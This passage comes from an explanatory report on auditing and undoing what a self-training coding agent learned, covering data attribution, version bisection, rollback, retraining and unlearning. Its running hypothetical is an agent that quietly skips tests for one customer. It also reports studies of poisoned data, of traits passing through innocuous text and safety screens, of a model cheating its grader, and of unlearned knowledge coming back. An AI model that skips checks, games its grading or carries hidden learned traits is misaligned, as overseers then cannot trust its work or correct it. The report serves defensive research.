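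Here $\theta$ stands for the trained weights. The gradient $\nabla\ell(\theta, z_i)$ is the direction in which the loss on the record rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. $H$ holds the second derivatives of the total training loss, which measure how strongly the other records resist a move in each direction. $\nabla\varphi(\theta)$ measures how the behaviour changes as the weights move. In a model with a single weight, let $\nabla\ell = -0.4$, $H = 2$ and $\nabla\varphi = 0.3$. The record then moved the weight by about 0.4/2 = 0.2 and the behaviour by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or six percentage points.

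Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, but for large models $H$ is too big to compute directly. For one of the coding agent's nightly adapters, which has 26.2 million numbers, $H$ would have about 690 trillion entries. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which probably hasn't happened after an update of 25 steps.

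Gradient tracing drops that assumption and follows the steps that training took. For a record used at step $s$ of $T$,

$$\Delta(z) \approx -\eta_s\, \nabla\varphi(\theta_T)^\top \big[(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\big]\, \nabla\ell(\theta_s, z)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $H_t$ holds the second derivatives at that step, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Reading from the right, the record pushed the weights in some direction, later steps stretched or shrank the push, and what remained at the end affected the behaviour. TracIn, a method from 2020, leaves out the bracket and simply multiplies gradients.

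This formula describes plain gradient descent, but most developers train with AdamW. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW and compares its rankings of training examples with the results of real retraining. On a Llama model with about one billion weights, the rank correlation was 0.28 to 0.67 for the AdamW version and 0.16 to 0.33 for the older formula, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy was highest at low learning rates and for examples used near the end of training, so the method is better suited to short updates like the coding agent's.

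MAGIC computes the influence function exactly, by working backwards through the whole training run. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA, removed a random 1% of the examples and retrained. MAGIC's predictions of the new losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, though they became less accurate as more data was removed. Two older methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, did no better than guessing. One MAGIC calculation covers every record but only one $\varphi$, and takes three to five times as long as the training run, which would be two to three and a half hours for the coding agent. MAGIC also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the factors $w_i$, so many ordinary training recipes have to be adjusted first.

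Many of an agent's records teach the same thing, which also makes attribution harder. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained models on invented facts and checked whether attribution methods could find the documents behind each one. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's share of correct documents fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25, an ordinary keyword search, did well throughout because each fact had distinctive words.

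Part of the trouble is that the loss has a small gradient on tokens the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the next token a probability of $p$, the usual gradient contains the factor $1-p$, so a token with a probability of 0.99 counts for a hundredth as much as it would without that factor. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and scored each document by its few highest-scoring tokens, and recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. The correction should matter for consolidation, since an agent tends to give high probabilities to text it wrote itself.

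Most attribution research studies models trained to imitate examples. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library, also supports GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in OpenClaw-RL. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one kind of attribution method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the conclusion they want.

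### Searching the stored versions

The company can narrow the search before it scores any records. Suppose version 30 skips the tests whenever a task mentions a particular customer, and version 0 does not. The company gives ten tasks that mention the customer to the version halfway between them, then repeats this within the half where the behaviour appeared. Each round rules out about half of the remaining nights.

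| Test | Version | Tasks without tests, out of 10 | First faulty night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 16 to 30 |
| 2 | 22 | 10 | 16 to 22 |
| 3 | 18 | 0 | 19 to 22 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 21 or 22 |
| 5 | 21 | 10 | 21 |

Five tests are enough for up to 32 nights, and these five took 50 runs of the agent instead of the 300 needed to test every version. But each result has to be right, because a mistake sends the search into the wrong half. If every test were wrong 5% of the time, all five would be right only 77% of the time. The habit must also persist once the agent has learned it. If the agent had picked it up on night 5, lost it by night 12 and picked it up again on night 21, the search would still return night 21 and miss night 5.

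The company then goes back to version 20, splits night 21's 400 records into 20 groups of 20, and repeats that night's training 20 times, leaving out a different group each time. If the fault disappears only when group 7 is missing, the company retrains another 20 times, leaving out a different record from that group each time. This takes 40 training runs, or 27 hours, instead of 400 runs. One more run with nothing left out should reproduce version 21. If it does not, the other results are hard to interpret.

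Random groups are often a poor choice because they separate similar records. If six records from urgent jobs for the customer all taught the habit, random grouping would probably spread them across five or six groups, and removing any one group might change nothing. Grouping the records by customer, tool or written lesson keeps similar ones together, and a keyword search for the customer's name would find that customer's records in seconds.

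### Records that act together

Leave-one-out effects are easy to interpret only if the effects of individual records add up. If either of two records is enough to teach the habit, leaving out one changes nothing, so both have an effect of zero. If the habit requires both records, leaving out either one removes it, so each record is assigned the full effect. In this second case, an auditor who trains on smaller and smaller sets of records, looking for one that still produces the habit, must eventually separate the pair, and then neither half produces it.

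*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which poisoned data did almost nothing until the researchers added clean data. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers in the resulting 5,000 examples contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model trained on these examples never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users or for no named user. A new copy trained on the combined data answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time, and never did so for anyone else. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

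Here the rate is zero without the poisoned lists and also zero without the clean lists, so each has an effect of 72 points. The two effects add up to 144 points, twice the actual change.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so training could link German to either. It favours the task, which is the larger feature, and an ordinary conversation does not involve the task. The clean examples contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Their model predicts that the student shows a fraction

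$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

of the trait. There are $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones, and $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L$ = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones gives 0.76.

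The effect also appeared with data other than numbers. Another experiment used records of a model cheating on its grading criteria, under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these records alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate was 15.7% when only a fifth of a training set of the same size was cheating records and the rest was honest answers under a normal instruction. Under the normal instruction, the rate stayed at 4.5%.

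A company's session store can easily have this structure, with hurried work for one customer among similar but careful work for everyone else. An auditor who tests the suspicious records by training on them alone could wrongly clear them. The fault might also appear on a night when every new record is clean, if the contrasting records arrive after the bad ones. This is a conjecture, because Clarke and colleagues mixed both kinds of record in one training set. They also used small models, and the German habit needed about 500 poisoned examples, more than one night's records would normally contain.

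The search also fails when the change is gradual. In the original example, the coding agent's test-running rate fell by half a point every night, from 90% to 75%. If the company calls a version faulty when its true rate is below 88%, the search returns night 5. With a limit of 85% it returns night 11, and with a limit of 80% it returns night 21, the same answer as for the customer fault. But here night 21 contributed only half a point of the 15-point fall. The company can tell the two cases apart by comparing versions 20 and 21, because only the sudden fault produces a large jump.

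For a gradual change, the company could repeat all 30 nights of training from version 0, leaving out every record of skipped tests, which would take 20 hours. This would not fully answer the question, because the later records depend partly on the earlier updates. If the company had dropped the first day's reports that lacked tests, the agent would have worked differently on the second day and left different records, but retraining on stored records holds that later experience fixed.

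### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The German number lists are an example of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A trait passes from one model to another through text that has nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. A teacher model is under instructions to love a certain animal, and continues lists of three-digit numbers.
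2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists without the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 22.0% with a rank-16 adapter and to 50.4% with rank 32. It was only 10.3% with rank 512, and the effect disappeared when training changed all the weights. The effect also largely disappeared when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. But Clarke and colleagues saw it when they fine-tuned all the weights of another model, although it faded during training in most of those runs.

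The teacher and student normally have to share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the teacher's bias slightly shifts which numbers it writes, and that only a student with the same internal structures can recover the bias from that shift. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched how often the teacher began its answers with each number. Between 40% and 92% of the transfer remained, so much of the signal was in these frequencies, which nobody reading the lists would notice.

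The coding agent meets all these conditions. It learns from text written by earlier versions of itself, through a rank-16 adapter, under the same instructions it works with. Suppose the company restores version 20 and retrains it on the sessions of later, faulty versions, after removing every session in which the agent skipped the tests. The remaining sessions look fine, but could still teach the agent to skip tests. Most of the evidence for this effect concerns preferences for animals, though Clarke and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a tendency to cheat in agent tasks passed from a teacher model to a student model.

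*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each student started as the original model and trained only on numbers produced by the previous generation. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the first student in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model mentioned them in none of 300 answers. When the researchers removed the standing instructions, the tenth student never mentioned owls, but its activations still leaned towards the owl direction on every prompt. The percentages come from three chains of models, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers.

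Reinforcement learning can transmit a trait too, even when the student trains only on its own text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a judge with a favourite animal scored a student's lists of invented syllables or numbers. The student's preferences moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 settings the researchers could evaluate. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and the researchers often found no change in the student's answers. An auditor of an agent that learns from a judge's scores should still examine the judge as well as the sessions.

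The student does not always acquire the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a related trait sometimes increases more than the original one, so a test for the teacher's known fault can miss what the student acquired. The weight update may be more informative than the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies such traits from the student's LoRA weights without access to that data.

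### Narrow lessons with broad effects

A record with an obvious flaw can also cause harmful behaviour unrelated to that flaw. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Models did not become misaligned when the training prompts included an explanation that the insecure code was for teaching.

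In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) investigated which training examples caused a model to give misaligned answers. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions on other topics, ten times each. Another model scored the answers. The original model gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time, but after training about 45% of answers were misaligned.

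The researchers then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Training on a random 5% of the data produced roughly the full effect. The estimates ranked the examples usefully, but the data was again redundant, so no small group of examples was necessary.

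The ranking also depended on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, while scores from different models often correlated much less, and sometimes negatively. The coding agent's auditor should therefore compute scores with the version that trained on the records. Paulo and colleagues could not explain what distinguished the most influential examples. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice scored somewhat higher, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score.

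Reading the records works better when good and bad ones are mixed. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on all 12,000 gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

| Method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers |
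|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe (activation classifier) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reads each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The same methods mostly failed on habits that arose from ordinary training. Rosser and Lee trained an OLMo model on 25,000 varied examples and looked for the source of seven habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like that, yet removing the 10% of examples that the methods ranked highest did not make the habit rarer. When they deleted all the bold formatting from the training data, the model used bold as often as before. Training on coding problems alone still produced even-handed "both sides" answers and a liberal lean. Refusing harmful requests was the only habit they could clearly reduce by removing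 examples.

Their best guess is that the model already had most of these habits as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any assistant-like training brings out the whole persona. Other findings fit this explanation. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for personas in a model's activations early in its original training, and they still worked after later training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that misalignment falls when researchers remove such a direction from the activations. If skipping tests belonged to a "hurried programmer" persona, many different records could bring it out, and an auditor might not find particular records that caused it.

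Screening each record for harmful content doesn't always prevent misalignment either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Scoring records before training

If personas have directions, an operator can check whether a record would push the model along a bad one before training on it. Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name persona vectors. To obtain the vector $v$ for a trait, researchers average the model's activations over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that do not. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score for a training example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$ as

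$$P(x,y) = v^\top\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

where $a$ is the activation vector and $y'$ is the answer that the model would give to $x$ now. A high score means the example shows more of the trait than the model already does. A cheaper version leaves out $y'$ and uses only $v^\top a(x,y)$.

Kowal and colleagues timed these methods on 1,000 examples. The faster version took 57 seconds, the full score 142 seconds, and influence functions 1,161 seconds plus the time to prepare $H^{-1}$. With either of the first two methods, the company could score a night's 400 records in under a minute. The faster scores worked well when the training data resembled the test questions. For a model trained on faulty mathematics, they sometimes found none of the examples that made it more "evil", and influence functions were more reliable.

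An agent that learns from its own sessions needs a different comparison. If the version in training generated the session, $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so the score averages zero whatever the agent's habits are. The agent then changes because of how sessions are selected or rewarded. The company should compare the sessions it keeps with those it discards, or the highly rewarded sessions with the rest.

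Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* uses a comparison of this kind on a fault that nobody planted. After training on 378,000 pairs of answers, each with one accepted and one rejected, OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests it had previously refused if they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Goodfire averaged the activation difference between the new and old models' answers to such requests, then looked for training pairs whose accepted and rejected answers differed in the same direction. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

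Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than a gradient method or a language model judge achieved. Once the vector existed, scoring all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 and $500 for the other two methods. A simpler filter, based on which model wrote each answer in the data, worked even better. Leaving out the data from the worst four of the twenty models reduced harmful answers by 84%.

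Such scores can also predict the effects of training. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* uses a set of preference pairs to predict which behaviours training will strengthen or weaken, and its predictions explained 90% of the variation in what the model learned. A vector for a named trait helps only with faults that someone has thought to name, and someone is unlikely to think of "skips the tests for one customer". Goodfire has also tried to find behaviours without naming them first, by grouping training pairs and test prompts whose activation differences point in the same direction. One group showed growing compliance with harmful requests, but Goodfire does not claim that the method alone would have rediscovered the role of the formatting instruction.

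## Undoing what was learned: rollback, retraining and unlearning

Suppose the company traces the customer fault to a single session record from night 21. Deleting that record from storage leaves the agent's weights as they are. What the company should do next depends on which of four aims it has:

- It may want to stop the behaviour. Software outside the model can do this within minutes, for instance by rejecting any report that has no test log attached.
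- It may want an earlier version back, with all that version's strengths and faults.
- It may want to remove the influence of particular data, so that the agent becomes what it would have been without the record.
- It may want the behaviour to stay away when training continues.

A method can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. For example, if the software rejects reports without test logs, the agent still tends to skip the tests, and the tendency shows again as soon as somebody removes the rule.

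Researchers have used the word "unlearning" for nearly all of this. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, list refusal training, fact editing, output filters and methods that make certain answers less likely as examples. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, but uses "untraining" for removing the influence of given examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour that those examples only illustrate.

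The difference matters for the coding agent. If five other records taught it the same habit more weakly, perfectly untraining the one record would leave their influence in place. That would satisfy a customer who had asked for the record's deletion, but not an engineer who wants the agent to run the tests.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

As before, $A(D)$ is the model that training on the records $D$ produces, or more exactly a distribution over possible models, because training involves random choices. Let $F$ be the records to remove. An unlearning procedure $U$ takes the trained model and $F$ and returns a new model. Unlearning is exact if

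$$U(A(D), F) \ \text{ has the same distribution as } \ A(D \setminus F)$$

Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be close, by a stated measure and within a stated tolerance. A common version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an output can depend on one person's data. For every set $R$ of possible models, it requires

$$\Pr[U(A(D), F) \in R] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in R] + \delta$$

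and the same inequality with the two models swapped. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both zero, unlearning is exact. Say that $R$ contains the versions that skip the tests in more than 12% of tasks, and that 20% of retrained models would fall in $R$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.01, an unlearned model may fall in $R$ with a probability of at most 1.105 × 0.20 + 0.01 = 23.1%.

Under both definitions, the unlearned model should match the retrained model, even where the retrained model behaves badly. If a version retrained without the record would still skip the tests in 10% of the customer's tasks, as version 0 did in general, the unlearned version should too. A version that always ran the tests for this customer would be safer but would not match the retrained model.

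Exact removal can also leave behaviour almost unchanged. Abdullah X scored his Llama model on the 400 deleted examples before and after their exact removal. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores was 0.015, on a scale from 0 to 1. He did not measure how much the model had learned from those examples, so there may have been little to remove.

### Rollback and separate adapters

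Rollback gives the strongest guarantee, because the company stored version 20 before the faulty record entered training. It requires no new training, and the company doesn't need to know which weights hold the habit. However, the agent loses everything it learned on nights 21 to 30. OpenAI accepted a similar loss when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o.

Version 20 doesn't have this fault but has passed only the nightly tests. The last fully audited version is version 0, and returning to it would discard what the agent learned from 12,000 session records. The company also has to restore the instructions, tools and text memory from the same date as the weights, or the old weights will run with ones that the faulty versions helped to shape.

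Removing an adapter exactly undoes its training only if no later training built on it. If the company had kept its adapters in separate files, it could switch off adapter 30 and get version 29 back exactly. Switching off adapter 21 alone would not exactly undo its training, because the company trained the next nine adapters on a model that already included it.

A company can design its system to meet that condition. Suppose it trains one adapter for each of its 50 customers, always on top of version 0. Deleting one customer's adapter then leaves the other 49 unchanged. Abdullah X describes two research systems that also confine training data to removable parts. S3T assigns different data to different small trained components, and LMEraser gives each portion of private data its own trainable prompt.

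How much capability is lost by training separate adapters depends on how much they would have gained from sharing. With 50 adapters, each would train on an average of only eight records a night. In the OpenClaw-RL experiments, a shared model learned simulated users' preferences faster than separate models did, but the Minecraft agent did better with separate adapters than with a shared one.

### Retraining from a stored stage

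Rollback throws away good records along with the bad one. To keep them, the company can return to version 20 and repeat the training without the bad record.

The idea comes from Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*. Their method, SISA, stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the training data into shards and train a separate model on each.
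2. Feed each shard to its model in slices, and save the weights before each new slice.
3. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To remove a record, reload the weights saved before its slice and retrain only that one model from there.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA processed eight removal requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On a dataset of house numbers, it processed 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs that is much harder to classify, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from models already trained to recognise images cut the accuracy loss to about two points.

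Sharding takes a lot of compute with language models. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) points out that with $n$ shards, every answer requires running $n$ models. Slicing requires little more than storage, and the coding agent's 30 stored versions are already slices of a single shard.

Removing one record from night 21 takes ten training runs. The company reloads version 20, repeats night 21 with 399 records, and then repeats nights 22 to 30 with 400 records each. The runs cover 3,999 records and, at 40 minutes a night, take six hours and 40 minutes.

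Scattered records take more retraining to remove, since the rerun has to begin before the earliest of them. Abdullah X calculates that removing $m$ records at random positions means repeating on average about $m/(m+1)$ of the training, even with a stored version of the model from before every record. That is half the training for one record, 75% for three and 95% for 20. In his tests, removing records from late in training meant rerunning 41% of the steps. Removing a random 5% of the records from a larger model meant starting again from the beginning, which took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

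"Training without the record" can also mean more than one thing. Abdullah X's method leaves the record's place in the training order empty. When he instead dropped the deleted records from their batches, or repacked the remaining records into full batches, the final weights differed from those his method produced in all four tests. None of the three procedures is wrong, but an operator who promises exact removal has to choose one beforehand and state which it is.

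### Records that the faulty agent produced

The definition of exact unlearning treats the rest of the training data as fixed. That assumption fails for an agent that trains on its own work. Version 21 did the next day's work, and its session records went into update 22. By night 30, versions 21 to 29 had produced 3,600 training records. If the company leaves out the one bad record and keeps these, the rerun satisfies the definition but still trains the agent on work done by the faulty versions.

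| Course of action | Training runs | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return to version 20 | 0 | Loses ten nights of learning |
| Repeat night 21 without the record, then stop | 1 | Loses nine nights of learning |
| Repeat nights 21 to 30 without the record | 10 | Trains on 3,600 records from faulty versions |
| Repeat the nine days of work as well | 10 | Needs 3,600 new agent sessions, without real users' reactions |

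Bhardwaj estimates $5 to $15 per run, so the new sessions in the last row would cost $18,000 to $54,000. The approach in the third row may be good enough for a fault with a rare trigger. If one task in 1,000 mentions the customer, only about four of the 3,600 records do, and the company can drop those too. Some risk remains, since a model can pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it. This approach fails for a gradual habit, because a large share of every night's records contain the fault.

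A faulty version's descendants are everything it produced and everything that builds on it, and records are only one kind. Restoring version 20 does not change the lessons for later training, the notes in the text memory, or the code added to the company's product without tests that version 21 and its successors may also have written.

In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair descendants. They sorted the main benchmarks and evaluations into 12 families and recorded which stages of a fault's history each family tests. Eleven families directly test whether stored material affects later behaviour. None directly tests rollback or checks that a deletion worked, though two families partly cover each. The grades describe a selection of studies and don't measure how well any defence performs.

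SafeEvolve, one of the defences in the survey, repairs or retires unsafe skills that an agent has stored. In the runs its developers evaluated, agents never retrieved a skill after it was retired. The evaluation did not establish what happened to other material derived from the retired skills.

Chen and colleagues explain that such evidence is hard to collect because a claim of recovery has to cover every place from which the fault could return, whereas one working path is enough to prove that an attack works. They recommend that operators isolate suspect material and record where it came from before deleting it, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find its descendants. A recovery report should then list which descendants the operator repaired and tested, and which it could not reach.

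A habit can survive a rollback through the agent's text memory, which the agent uses every day. Suppose version 24 wrote a note that this customer prefers quick reports without tests. After a rollback, version 20 receives the note in its context and skips the tests. That session becomes a training record, and the next update puts the habit back into the weights. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes the opposite route, called "backflow", in which a model's weights regenerate information deleted from its text memory. The company therefore has to clean both the memory and the weights before the agent goes back to work.

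### Subtracting a weight difference

Since the company stored each night's adapter, it could also keep version 30 and subtract night 21's contribution:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{30} - B_{21}A_{21}$$

Subtracting one night's weight change takes seconds, but the result is generally different from a retrained model. For example, a model might have one weight, which each night's training moves halfway towards the value that suits that night's records. Version 20 has a weight of 0. Night 21's records suit a value of 8, so version 21 has a weight of 4. Night 22's records suit a value of 0, so version 22 has a weight of 2. Subtracting night 21's change of 4 leaves −2, while retraining without night 21 would have left the weight at 0. The subtraction removes too much because night 22 had already undone half the change. If later nights had reinforced the change, subtraction would have removed too little.

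The subtraction also removes what the model learned from the other 399 records. A more selective version requires one training run. The company repeats night 21's training from version 20 without the bad record, using the same order and random seeds, and subtracts the resulting weights from those of the original version 21. The company then subtracts this difference, which is the bad record's direct effect on that night's update, from version 30. Later updates may have amplified or weakened the effect, so the company has to test the result like any other new version.

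### Gradient and representation methods

Most published unlearning methods use neither stored versions nor a record of how training went. They take a finished model and train it a little further, in the opposite direction. Gradient difference, for example, minimises

$$L = -\ell(F) + \ell(K)$$

where $\ell(F)$ is the average loss on the material to remove and $\ell(K)$ the average loss on a sample of material to keep. The minus sign makes training raise the loss on $F$, so the unwanted answers become less likely. That loss has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when the model gives the unwanted token a probability of 0.01, and 9.2 at 0.0001. Training can therefore push the model far past the point where a retrained one would be.

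Other methods try to limit the damage. KL minimisation replaces the second term with a penalty for departing from the old model's probabilities on $K$. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the unwanted answers as rejected ones and uses a reference copy of the model to limit the change. Representation methods such as RMU disrupt the model's activations on the unwanted material rather than targeting the answers.

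*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these methods on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. The models had learned all the answers and then had to forget 200 of them. The table shows the percentage of word overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones. In the columns marked "with memory", software added notes from a text memory to the model's context.

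| Model and method | Removed questions | Removed, with memory | Kept questions | Kept, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before unlearning | 49.8 | not tested | 50.2 | not tested |
| Gradient difference | 43.5 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 69.7 |
| KL minimisation | 47.9 | 45.9 | 50.4 | 71.2 |
| NPO | 27.0 | 32.1 | 34.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, before unlearning | 43.6 | not tested | 43.4 | not tested |
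| Gradient difference | 20.9 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 52.6 |
| KL minimisation | 16.8 | 30.1 | 19.1 | 48.8 |
| NPO | 21.9 | 27.5 | 24.7 | 51.6 |

For each model, the method that removed the most also did the most damage. KL minimisation lowered Qwen's score by 26.8 points on the removed questions and 24.3 on the kept ones, which is closer to general damage than to selective forgetting. The comparison includes no retrained model, so the scores measure suppression, not how close any method came to unlearning in the strict sense.

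Adding memory raised the score on removed questions in five of the six cases. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning took out of the weights. Their own description of the setup weakens this conclusion, because the memory contained no record of the removed authors and so could not have supplied the answers. It may have helped the model recall something still in its weights, or only led it to phrase its answers more like the correct ones, which raises a score based on shared words. A memory that contained the unwanted lesson would be a more direct problem.

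The result of gradient unlearning also depends on when the model learned the material. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to one dataset, which had taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. When the models had learned that dataset last, the probability of refusals fell least in 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, and in one model it rose. Training order changed the effect on mathematics scores by more than 20 percentage points.

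Yu and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in a simple linear model. If two models differ by $\Delta_0$ before unlearning, then after $t$ steps of gradient ascent on the forget set $F$ they differ by

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t\, \Delta_0$$

where $M$ depends on the step size and the data in $F$. In a direction where $M$ equals 0.1, the gap grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰ = 6.7 in 20 steps. Two models with the same training data and different histories move apart, so both cannot end up close to the same retrained model.

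This result covers methods that use gradients from the forget set alone, but not retraining from a stored version, which follows the history step by step. An operator that retrains every night adds 30 training stages to that history in a month. A habit learned last night may be harder to remove with gradient unlearning than the same habit learned three weeks ago, though last night's update is also the easiest to roll back.

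### What comes back after further training

If a method has only suppressed knowledge, a little more training can bring it back. In a strict test, researchers divide the facts to be removed into two groups, make the model unlearn both, retrain it on one and then question it about the other. Any recovery in the second group must come from what was still in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 88% of the removed knowledge came back in tests of this kind.

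*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports a similar weakness in three methods, including its own, K-FADE. The methods lowered a model's score on a benchmark of hazardous biological knowledge, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost performance within 200 steps. K-FADE held up best when the fine-tuning text was general, but not when it was related to the removed subject.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, measured recovery on TOFU with a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. The table shows how much the model's answers to removed questions overlapped with the correct answers. The score was 92.2 before unlearning. "Unrelated training" means training on 1,000 general instructions. For the last two columns, they retrained the model on a tenth of the removed questions and tested it on the rest, with and without a defence they had developed.

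| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated training | After retraining on a tenth | Same, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.0 | 21.6 | 44.8 | 24.6 |
| RMU | 14.6 | 20.9 | 89.1 | 53.0 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 19.2 | 18.8 | 15.8 |

RMU had the lowest score just after unlearning but recovered almost completely, so testing only at that point can rank the methods in the wrong order. NPO hardly recovered at all. But *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that a Llama 2 model quickly regained what NPO had removed when it was retrained on the whole set of removed questions. Only full retraining without the data resisted relearning better than that paper's own method.

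NPO resisted relearning, but on questions about real people it also cut the Qwen model's accuracy from 81% to 55% on facts the model was supposed to keep. A model can resist relearning simply because it has become worse at everything. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that the size of an unlearning update is a misleading guide to how well it will last, since a random or destructive update also moves the weights a long way. They get better predictions by checking whether the update changes weights that matter for the removed material and spares those that matter for the rest.

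Harmless training data can also undo unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies shared sentence structure as a main cause. In an experiment with invented authors, training on similarly structured questions about other authors was enough to restore names that the model had stopped producing. An agent's session records have much the same structure, with the same instructions, tools and style of report, so every nightly update resembles the kind of training that brings removed material back.

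Compression can also undo unlearning. Yoon and colleagues list quantisation, which rounds a model's weights, among the changes that can reveal supposedly forgotten information. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, and the compressed format stores only multiples of 0.1. Both values round to 0.3, so compression erases the correction. If the company compresses its agent every morning, it has to test the compressed version.

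### Making a removal last

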